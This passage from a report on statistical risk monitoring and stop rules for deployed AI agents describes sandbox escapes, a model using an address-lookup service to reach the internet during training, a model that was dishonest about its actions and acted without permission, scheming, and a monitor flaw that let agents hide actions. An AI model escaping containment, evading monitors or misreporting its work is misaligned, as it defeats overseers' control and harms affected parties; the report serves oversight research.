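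Like the charges on a ledger, the tolls can be set too low, in which case the reserve covers the tolls but not the real losses. A car insurer can base its prices on millions of past accidents, but a new trick has no past claims. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler add that *Insuring Every Action* ties the reserve to one agent's sequence of actions, so it wouldn't account for fifty agents buying at once.

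A real insurer would at least have a strong reason to get the prices right, since it would lose money if they were too low. It would probably also insist on fixed caps like the shop's, because without them it couldn't tell how large a claim it might have to pay.

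## Monitoring the failure rate after release

Caps and ledgers limit what a wrong decision costs, but they don't show whether the agent has started making them more often. Suppose the agent's tests before release supported a rate below 3 undeserved refunds in 10,000 requests. Since then, the vendor may have updated the model, or fraudsters may have found more convincing false claims. The shop therefore has senior employees audit one request in twenty, chosen at random, or about 137 a day. It also needs a rule for deciding when the audits show that the rate is above the limit.

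### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

In an ordinary significance test, the shop would calculate how likely results at least this bad would be if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, and raise an alarm if that probability was below 5%. At the limit, the chance that a day's 137 audits contain any failure is about 4%, so a daily test would raise an alarm for even one failure. That false-alarm rate is tolerable for one day, but over 30 days an agent exactly at its limit would have a 71% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

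If a team pools all the audits since release and tests the total every day, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. The running total fluctuates by chance and, given enough time, will cross a threshold set for a single test. A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) tossed a fair coin 200 times and tested at five points whether it was fair. Each test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but at least one of the five wrongly rejected the fair coin in 16.5% of runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% for 100 looks at a simulated comparison of two groups of pupils. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), the rate can reach 100% if someone keeps collecting data and stops at the first significant result.

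The shop could divide the permitted 5% among all its looks, for example half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. But the tenth look would then get only 0.005%, so it would require overwhelming evidence. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that such corrections waste much of the data, because they don't account for the overlap between the results of successive looks.

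### A bet against the claim

An e-process avoids the problem by treating monitoring as gambling. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each request against the claim that the failure rate is within its limit. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly at the limit, so if the gambler still wins a lot of money, the claim is probably false.

To set the odds, the shop picks a higher rate that it would want to detect. Let p₀ be the limit, 3 in 10,000, and q the higher rate, here 10 in 10,000. The evidence E starts at 1, and each audited request changes it:

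after a failure, E becomes E × q/p₀ = E × 3.33

after a success, E becomes E × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = E × 0.9993

If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the average multiplier is 0.0003 × 3.33 + 0.9997 × 0.9993, which is 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit, and if the rate is lower, the gambler should expect to lose. Ramdas and Wang (2024) prove in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that odds set at the limit are also valid for every lower rate, and that no other valid bet grows faster on average if the true rate is q.

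The shop raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20. Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often this happens by mistake. If the claim is true, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, 1/α is 20. Suppose each gambler starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20. Fair or losing bets can't raise the gamblers' average wealth above $1, whatever the stopping rule, so at most one gambler in 20 can reach $20. If more did, the average would exceed $1. The argument doesn't depend on when or how often anyone looks. In the two simulations above, e-processes raised false alarms in 3.1% of runs with the coin and about 2% with the pupils. These rates stayed below 5% partly because the inequality covers monitoring that never ends.

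Now suppose the agent's rate has risen to 10 in 10,000. After 6,000 audited requests with six failures, the evidence is 3.33⁶ × 0.9993⁵⁹⁹⁴, or about 20.6, and the alarm sounds. Luck can easily halve or double the time this takes. Three failures within the first 880 audits would be enough. The delay in days depends on how many requests the shop audits, at $5 each:

| Requests audited | Typical time to alarm | Undeserved refunds by then | Loss by then | Yearly cost of audits |
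|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 days | 6 | $2,400 | $5 million |
| 1 in 20 | 6 weeks | 120 | $48,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 months | 600 | $240,000 | $50,000 |

Auditing one request in twenty costs more than the $200,000 a year that the directors were willing to lose. If only one in a hundred is audited, the agent's failures can cost more than that before anyone notices them.

The bet gives a $20 refund and a $2,000 refund equal weight, but the shop can also base the bet on the dollars lost. At the limit, the expected loss is 0.0003 × $400, or 12 cents per request. If x is the loss in dollars on an audited request, the multiplier 1 + 0.00583 × (x − 0.12) averages at most 1 whenever the expected loss is at most 12 cents. A success still multiplies the evidence by 0.9993 and a $400 failure by 3.33, but a $20 failure multiplies it by only 1.12 and a $2,000 failure by 12.7.

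### Small rises and late changes

If the true failure rate is 5 in 10,000, which is well above the limit, the bet on 10 in 10,000 loses evidence on average, because failures are too rare to make up for the small loss on every success. The bet breaks even at a true rate of about 5.8 in 10,000. The shop can instead split the starting dollar between a bet on 5 in 10,000 and a bet on 10 in 10,000, and add up the winnings. Detecting a rise to 10 in 10,000 then takes about 7,300 audits instead of 6,000. Detecting a rise to 5 in 10,000 takes about 67,000 audits, or 16 months if the shop audits one request in twenty, and no choice of odds makes a small excess over a small limit quick to detect.

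A long period with few failures also makes a later increase slower to detect. If the agent fails on only 1 in 10,000 requests for a year, the evidence that the failure rate is too high falls below a trillionth of its starting value. If the rate then jumps to 10 in 10,000, the evidence takes another 15 months to return to where it started.

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest continually starting new tests and raising the alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, because one of the tests will eventually raise a false alarm. The guarantee now covers only the average time before that happens. If the shop starts a new test each month with a threshold of 20, that average is at least 20 months. If it started one with every audit, the same threshold would guarantee an average of only 20 audits, so the shop would need a much higher threshold to get the same 20 months.

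### Tracking a running average

Podkopaev and Ramdas's main method compares a model's performance in use with its performance before release. Before release, the developer uses labelled test cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate. After release, the monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate so far, using a method that keeps the bound valid at every moment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen beforehand. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the probability that the upper bound is wrong plus the probability that the lower bound is ever wrong. The losses must have a known maximum, but the cases don't have to keep coming from the same distribution. The open-source library MAPIE includes an implementation.

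The tolerance keeps harmless changes from triggering an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones and set the monitor to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits to one side consistently raised errors enough to trigger an alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. A monitor that only detected unusual images could not have identified which distortion caused that many errors.

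For the refund agent, a fixed limit is better than a comparison with the test before release. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, 1,000 test cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, or 250 in 10,000, on the error rate before release. They note that their method also works with a fixed limit.

The running average matches the directors' decision, which was about a year's expected loss, but it reacts slowly. If the agent fails on 1 request in 10,000 for 300 days and then on 10 in 10,000, the average takes another 86 days to pass 3 in 10,000, even if the shop audits everything. The bet tests a stricter claim, that the failure rate is within the limit on every request, given what came before. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops such tests for a fixed risk limit. An alarm may reflect one bad month in a year that will still end within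 budget. It is still useful, because the shop can't know whether the next month will be better.

Some models also change while in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights to the inputs it receives, without labels for the correct answers. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to such models. It tracks the errors of whichever version handled each case, and uses the model's uncertainty in place of the missing labels.

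Suppose the model was uncertain but right on 2% of labelled cases before release, and is uncertain on 9% of cases in use. If the share of uncertain but right answers hasn't grown, at least 7% of its answers are now wrong. This still holds if that share has grown a little, provided confident errors have grown by at least as much. Schirmer and colleagues reset the cut-off for "uncertain" after each update by running the new version on the old labelled cases. When they added heavy noise to photographs, their alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method, and it did not go off on unaltered photographs. It also went off for a model that had adapted so badly that it gave every photograph the same label.

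The assumption failed in one case, when a model that did not adapt faced the heaviest noise, and nobody can check it without labels. It would be a poor basis for monitoring refunds. If the rate at which the agent is uncertain but right shifted by a few cases in 10,000, the shift would be much larger than the shop's limit, and the agent may be entirely confident about a forged photograph that fools it.

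### Verdicts that arrive late or never

Random audits need the weakest assumptions. They require only that the audited requests are chosen unpredictably and that the verdicts are reliable. Complaints can't replace audits, because a customer who received an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

Late verdicts can bias the monitor even when audits are chosen at random. Suppose employees settle plain cases the same day but take six weeks over doubtful ones while they wait for the courier's records. If the shop enters verdicts as they arrive, the successes come first and the evidence stays too low. The shop should enter them in the order of the requests, which makes the monitor six weeks late. Added to the six weeks that the audits need, this delay lets an agent that fails on 10 in 10,000 requests lose about $94,000, nearly half the year's budget, before the alarm.

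An automated grader can judge every request immediately, and the shop can use audits to correct for the grader's mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Suppose the grader finds undeserved refunds in 12 of every 10,000 unaudited requests. Among audited requests, it finds them in 10 of every 10,000, while employees find them in 8. The grader seems to overcount by 2, so the shop subtracts 2 from 12 and estimates 10 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, provided that the audited requests are a random sample of the same stream. With a good grader, the estimate varies less, so the shop can detect a real rise sooner.

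The gain in their tests was modest. They monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. With one labelled answer per step, the older method raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 machine-graded answers per step moved the alarm to about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1, the best grader they tried. Their default setting also allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, five times what the shop allows. At very low failure rates, the correction is the limiting factor because it depends on failures that employees find. If the failure rate is at the shop's limit, employees doing 137 audits a day find about one failure every 24 days.

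If it takes months to learn whether a system's outputs were correct, an organisation may have only indirect signals of failure. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven kinds, including changes in the inputs, changes in the model's scores, and disagreement between models. Solozobov tested three of them on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes in the data and periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. Combined, the three signals detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only which transactions were fraudulent.

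More data wouldn't fix this, because a monitor that tracks only inputs can't detect anything when the inputs stay the same. Fraudsters try to create this situation. If they learn to write like honest customers, the messages and photographs will look normal while more of the refunds are undeserved.

Solozobov also scores how adequate the evidence is, from 0 to 1, based on how complete, recent, reliable and representative it is. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.242 when the nature of fraud had changed and 0.418 when nothing had. Both are below the 0.5 that Solozobov suggests as a minimum, so an organisation would lack adequate evidence even if its model was working perfectly. Solozobov chose the weights and cut-offs, and leaves each organisation to decide how to respond to a low score. The shop would have good reason to audit more requests in a week when the mix of messages suddenly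 changed, but it should not take a lack of change as reassurance.

### Alarms in all 135 runs

Ville's inequality guarantees few false alarms only if its assumptions hold. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) checked what happens on real data. They had three AI models forecast five streams of measurements, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A small program corrected each forecast as the results came in, and a monitor tested whether the stream had changed enough for the program to adapt faster.

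The monitor tested whether the forecast errors were exchangeable. It ranked each new error against recent ones, bet on unusual ranks, and raised an alarm when its winnings reached 20. If the errors had been exchangeable, we would expect at most about 7 of the 135 runs to raise an alarm. All 135 did, each between 18 and 1,340 times.

Han and Qu then fed the same monitor artificial errors that were exchangeable, and it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the code wasn't at fault. In another test, they gave the whole system artificial data with no change in it. The monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, dozens of times in most of them, which means that the correcting program itself had made the errors non-exchangeable. The experiment doesn't show which part of the program was responsible. In the real streams, overlap between forecasts also made the errors non-exchangeable. Each forecast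 covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of them, and a bad forecast was usually followed by another.

Many of these alarms were technically correct, because the errors were not exchangeable and real weather changes. But an alarm that always sounds doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

Acting on the alarms made the system perform worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the program in its fast-adapting state, and its peak error was 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the errors grew out of control in all six runs. Even on artificial data with real changes, which the monitor was meant to handle, it slowed the system's adaptation. The useful part was a simple rule that limited the influence of extreme errors, and that rule needs no statistical guarantee.

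The refund monitor doesn't assume exchangeability, but dependence between requests can still cause it to raise an alarm. If an order database goes out of date for an hour and the agent fails ten times in a row, the chance of failure during that hour is far above the limit, even if the yearly average is within it. Three audited failures in a row multiply the evidence by 37. Auditing requests at random reduces this problem. If one request in twenty is audited, a run of ten failures has only about a 1% chance of including three audited ones. As Han and Qu recommend, before relying on the monitor the shop should run it on data known to be sound, such as old requests that employees have checked, to see how often it raises an alarm.

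Han and Qu also conclude that a monitor needs a response whose cost stays limited when the alarm is false. Doubling the shop's audits for two weeks would cost about $9,600, while switching the agent off and having employees handle everything for two weeks would cost about $190,000. Automatically retraining the agent on recent requests would be riskier than either, since it might produce a worse agent and more alarms. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested e-processes on a robot controlled by a learned model. The monitors reduced the number of unsafe runs when combined with an intervention defined in advance. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the observations no longer support the safety claim, not that an accident is about to happen.

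### More failures or different cases

An alarm also doesn't show why failures have increased. The January sale described earlier raised the failure rate to 4.8 in 10,000 because more of the claims were for furniture, although the agent was no worse at judging them than before. The shop is still over its limit and has to act, but it should send furniture claims to employees until the sale ends rather than repair the agent.

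*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies a similar problem in mortgage lending, where lenders use models to predict which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, so the predicted chances of early repayment are too low even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu describes each loan's chance of early repayment using a level, which moves all loans up or down together, and a slope, which measures how strongly the model's scores are related to who repays early.

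Xu isolates the slope by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and looking only at which loans were repaid. Suppose the model gives one loan twice the odds of another, and exactly one of the two is repaid early. The probability that it is the first loan is 2/3 if the scores are right, whether rates are high or low, and 1/2 if the scores no longer distinguish the loans. Multiplying such comparisons month by month gives an e-process that is unaffected by changes in the general level. A separate monitor tracks the level. If only the level has moved, the lender adjusts all the predictions together, and if the slope has fallen too far, the lender reviews the model.

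Xu applied both monitors to American mortgages held or guaranteed by Freddie Mac, using a sample of 20,000 loans for each month. In data from 2016 to 2025, the level alarm first sounded in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main slope alarm never sounded for either model, which meant only that the slope had stayed above its minimum. A more sensitive rule, which detects any change in the slope, found a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

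Much of the monthly movement in AUROC that a manager might read as a model getting better or worse could have come from chance and a changing set of loans. Xu simulated each month with the real loans, the real number of repayments and a slope that never changed. For the retrained model, the simulated month-to-month variance in AUROC was 70% of the variance observed in the later data and 78% of that observed in data from 2004 to 2015. The uncertainty is wide, at 48% to 100% for the later period.

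The shop could do something similar with its suspicion scores. If it finds more failures, but they still tend to be the requests with the highest scores, it can lower the handover threshold. If failures start to appear among requests with low scores, the score has stopped working and a new threshold won't help much. But Xu's slope analysis uses only months with at least five early repayments, and at its limit the shop's audits find about one failure a month. The shop would have to pool several months or add known undeserved claims, as it does when testing its reviewers.

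### What a rate monitor misses

Every method here relies on failures that have already happened. That is acceptable when a failure costs $400 and the shop can afford a few hundred of them a year, but it doesn't protect the shop from a failure large enough to ruin it the first time, such as an agent deleting all the order records. The shop could set the odds so that one such event raised the alarm, but the records would already be gone. A clean history doesn't rule out such failures either. By the rule of three, a million requests without a disaster are consistent with a rate of one in about 330,000, or three disasters a year. The shop has to rely on permissions and caps that prevent this kind of harm the first time.

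A monitor also can't count harm that nobody labels. The shop's auditors look for undeserved refunds, so an agent could insult customers, reveal their addresses to strangers, or wrongly refuse people who then give up, all for years without changing the measured failure rate. A forgery that fooled the auditors would count as a success. The shop can find some of these cases by asking auditors to note anything that seems wrong, whether or not it fits the definition of a failure, and by phoning a random sample of customers whose claims the agent refused.

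## Deciding when to release, restrict or stop the system

Somebody has to decide whether the test results are good enough to release the agent, and whether it should keep working after an alarm. In industries such as nuclear power, people base these decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What a safety case contains

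Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. The shop's might look like this:

| Part | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | For written requests in English about orders from the past 90 days, the expected loss from undeserved refunds is at most $200,000 a year |
| Argument | Ordinary errors, attacks and unforeseen causes each have a share of the limit, and if each stays within its share, the total stays within the limit |
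| Evidence | 10,000 test requests without an undeserved refund, 300 planted claims that reviewers all caught, and proofs of the payment caps |
| Assumptions | The vendor has not changed the model, new requests resemble the tested ones, and senior employees judge correctly |
| Risk owner | The finance director |

People most often leave out the argument. Ten thousand clean tests support the claim about ordinary errors but provide almost no evidence about attacks, and the shop may notice this only when it has to write down which evidence supports which share of the risk budget. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

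Each assumption needs someone to check it and a planned response if it is false. For example, if the vendor updates the model, the safety case lapses until the shop has tested the new version.

The risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported using a training method to cut scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. If a company releases such a model, someone there has to accept the remaining risk of scheming.

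### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but their safety case also covers their design decisions. Safety cases for AI models tend to start when the model is finished and rest on testers having found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training, cover choices such as what data to use, and continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

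This is a fair criticism, but AI developers can explain less about their designs than aircraft engineers can. An engineer can explain why a fan blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can predict how a language model will behave from a list of training choices. The argument therefore has to rely more on testing. The shop rents its model, so it can describe the design of only the parts it controls, such as the agent's tools and permissions.

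Feakins and colleagues also note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest using the ALARP rule to address this problem. But if the possible loss is infinite, no safeguard is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would avoid this, although someone would still have to choose the limit.

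### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm from a mistaken decision by releasing a system to a few users first, which software engineers call a canary release. Bhati (2026) suggests in *Beyond Code Generation* that a high-risk software change may need independent tests, a review by the code's owners and a canary release, while a change to documentation needs far less.

The shop could give its agent 1% of requests, then 10%, then all of them. At 1%, even the original agent, which failed on 2% of requests, would cost the shop about $220 a day instead of $22,000. But small stages produce little evidence. One percent of requests is about 27 a day, and the original agent would have a 58% chance of getting through a day without a failure. At 10%, the shop would need more than five weeks to collect 10,000 decisions, and would have to audit all of them. Fraudsters may not bother with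 an agent that handles one claim in a hundred, so seeing no attacks in the first stage is poor evidence about attacks in later stages.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for its models. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes (isolated computer environments). OpenAI's employees then use it for their work, and finally outsiders get access. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

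Models have failed at these stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved badly in ways the earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended employees' access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Later in the year it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. The cancellation is decent evidence that internal tests can block a release, though OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling, because it had released the predecessor less than a month before.

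### Error budgets

Once a system is in use, its operators need a rule for when to slow down releases. Software companies often use an error budget, which is the amount of failure that a service's target allows over a period. For instance, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once the budget is used up, they work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

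The shop's allowance for ordinary errors is 300 undeserved refunds a year, or 25 a month. If the agent makes 75 in a month, three times the budgeted rate, and continued at that rate, it would use up the year's allowance in four months and lose the shop $120,000.

The shop won't see all 75 failures. If it audits one request in twenty, it will find about four and multiply by 20 to estimate the total. An agent exactly at its limit would produce four or more audited failures by chance in about one month in 26, so the first response to a bad month should cause little disruption. The shop can wait for stronger statistical evidence before doing anything more disruptive.

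Software teams may use what is left of an error budget for riskier releases. The shop can do something similar with errors that cost only its own money. If the agent has made only 100 errors by November, the shop could send fewer cases to reviewers and save money. It shouldn't do this with an allowance for wrongful refusals, because the extra errors would harm customers.

### Choosing a response

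The right response depends on the cause. If 50 of the 75 errors are in furniture claims, the shop can send all furniture claims to employees, which would bring the agent back to about 25 errors a month. If a gang is exploiting the agent, it makes more sense to narrow the agent's permissions, for example with a lower monthly cap per customer or a three-day hold on payments. If the errors began with a new version of the agent, the shop can roll back to the old one, as long as the vendor still offers it.

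Shutting down the agent is much more expensive. Employees would cost about $96,000 a week to handle every request, whereas 75 errors a month cost about $7,000 a week. A shutdown saves money only if the agent is paying more than about 240 undeserved refunds a week, or 1.25% of requests. The work would also take about 100 employees, so a shop that keeps only a few reviewers must decide in advance which requests will wait. The shop also has to freeze any payments the agent has already ordered, since they could otherwise go out after it stops.

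The shop should write its conditions for restarting before it needs them, for example:

> The agent may restart once engineers have reproduced the failure and found its cause, the repaired agent has handled 10,000 new requests without an undeserved refund, and the finance director has signed a revised safety case. It will handle 10% of requests at first.

During a shutdown, the shop can collect this evidence quickly by running the agent alongside its staff, as it did before release. At about 2,700 requests a day, 10,000 comparisons take about four days. Senior employees can then check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. If fraud caused the shutdown, four days without an incident are weak evidence that the agent is safe, so the shop should also test it on many variations of the trick that worked.

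### The cost of delay

If harm occurs at a steady rate, then

loss before the stop = rate of harm × (detection time + response time)

Response time includes the time people take to look at an alert and decide what to do, and the time the stop takes to work. The gang took $40,000 a day from the shop and went unnoticed for two days, for a loss of $80,000. If employees need another four hours to stop it, the loss rises to about $87,000. Cutting those four hours to 35 seconds would save less than $7,000, while noticing the gang a day earlier would save $40,000.

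The balance is different if monitoring detects a problem within minutes but people take hours to respond. Delay also does more damage if the harm is growing. If losses double every hour, the last hour before the stop adds about as much loss as all the earlier hours combined.

### OpenAI's pause in September

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and expanding its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets out a stopping rule for the most serious alerts, which suggest that a model has crossed a critical security boundary. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.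 The rule is sensible because work stops when staff are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes an incident on September 20. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. It found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send messages to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question by saying that the capital of France is Paris, the model sent 18 more questions.

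In its safety case for this training, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

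The response was much slower. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was roughly nine-tenths of the total delay. If the August rule covered this alert, as it presumably should have, staff exceeded its 30-minute limit by about two hours.

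OpenAI later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems in further tests. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on October 1.

OpenAI abandoned the model involved and restarted the others with narrower permissions. After the Hugging Face attack, it had kept a few internet connections for purposes such as logging, but its own attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI therefore decided to train its frontier models without any live internet access, which is safer than fixing one route when others may remain.

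In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identity number, and any job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, software checks that the job still has permission. A job loses access to model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request.

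A faster switch alone would have made little difference in September, because the 35 seconds begin when the order is given, but sending the order automatically would have made a large difference. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. With both changes, the September run would have lost access to the model within about 16 minutes of the breach. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a job may keep running without the model. A program the agent had already started might therefore continue, and the sandbox would have to contain it.

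OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had been as slow as they were in September, they would have responded more than a day before the breach. But the replay is weak evidence about future attacks because OpenAI expanded the monitoring with this attack in mind. The September detection is better evidence because nobody had planned it, but it is a single case, and OpenAI's figures would not include breaches that the monitors missed.

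### Waymo's freeway pause

Unlike OpenAI, which set its own conditions for restarting, Waymo has to satisfy a regulator. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the company's driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo also suspended paid freeway rides everywhere else. Its cars continued to work on city streets, so the restrictions narrowed their operating domain without shutting down the service.

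According to Waymo, the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. A risk budget that counted only injuries would not have included them, and the company's average injury rate could remain excellent. The regulator acted because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The shop could likewise count near misses, such as undeserved refunds that only the spending cap stopped.

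Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, partly because of similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. Whatever it changed did not fully solve the problem. This time, California will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Tests in varied construction zones would be much better evidence of that than more miles on open freeways, where cars seldom meet a closed lane. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a wrong entry would put the failure rate below 1% per encounter, with 95% confidence.

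### How stopping rules fail

A company can avoid stopping the agent by raising the limit it has just reached. After a month with 75 errors, the shop's manager might argue that January is always unusual and that the limit should have been 80. The manager may be right, but at that point nobody can easily tell a good reason from an excuse. Changes to the limit should take effect only in the next budget period, with the approval of someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the agent running.

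OpenAI rewrote its safety framework as Astra approached the highest cybersecurity threshold, but there is little sign that the company was trying to avoid that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applies the old framework, classes Astra as the first model to reach that level, and requires stronger safeguards for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the framework does allow OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had increased.

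Reclassifying incidents has the same effect as raising the limit and is harder to notice. If the manager relabels 50 of the 75 undeserved refunds as "goodwill payments", the month appears to be exactly on plan. The shop should keep the senior employees' original verdicts, and those employees shouldn't report to the agent's manager. Even if nobody changes a label, the count can depend on how an incident is defined. Waymo had no incidents in early November if only collisions count, but four if every car that did something dangerous counts.

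Installing a new version can also let an agent exceed its yearly error budget. Suppose the agent has used 200 of its 300 permitted errors by March, and the shop then installs an update. If the count returns to zero, four versions a year could make 1,200 errors without any one of them exceeding 300. The directors limited the loss for the year, so the new version has 100 errors left. The old version's test results, however, shouldn't carry over without good reason. Monthly budgets have a milder form of the reset problem, since an agent that makes 25 errors in the last week of January can make 25 more in the first week of February. A limit on any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

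Commercial pressure makes all of these more tempting, and it grows the longer a pause lasts. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, as saying that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value" Waymo could unlock. Taxis that can't use freeways are much less attractive for those trips. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The leaders responsible for the company's growth therefore also decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

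### What outside assessors can add

Nearly everything known about the September incident, including how quickly staff noticed it, comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. An outsider with access to the records could check all of this.

A pilot review shows how useful such access can be. For three weeks in July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside OpenAI to examine its AI monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers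 had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

In November, OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by four organisations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

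None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, so they will not establish whether staff obey the 30-minute rule. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for these assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

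Outside assessors matter more as companies hand safety work to AI. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model makes a change and another approves it. Outside assessors can supply some of that evidence by running their own tests.

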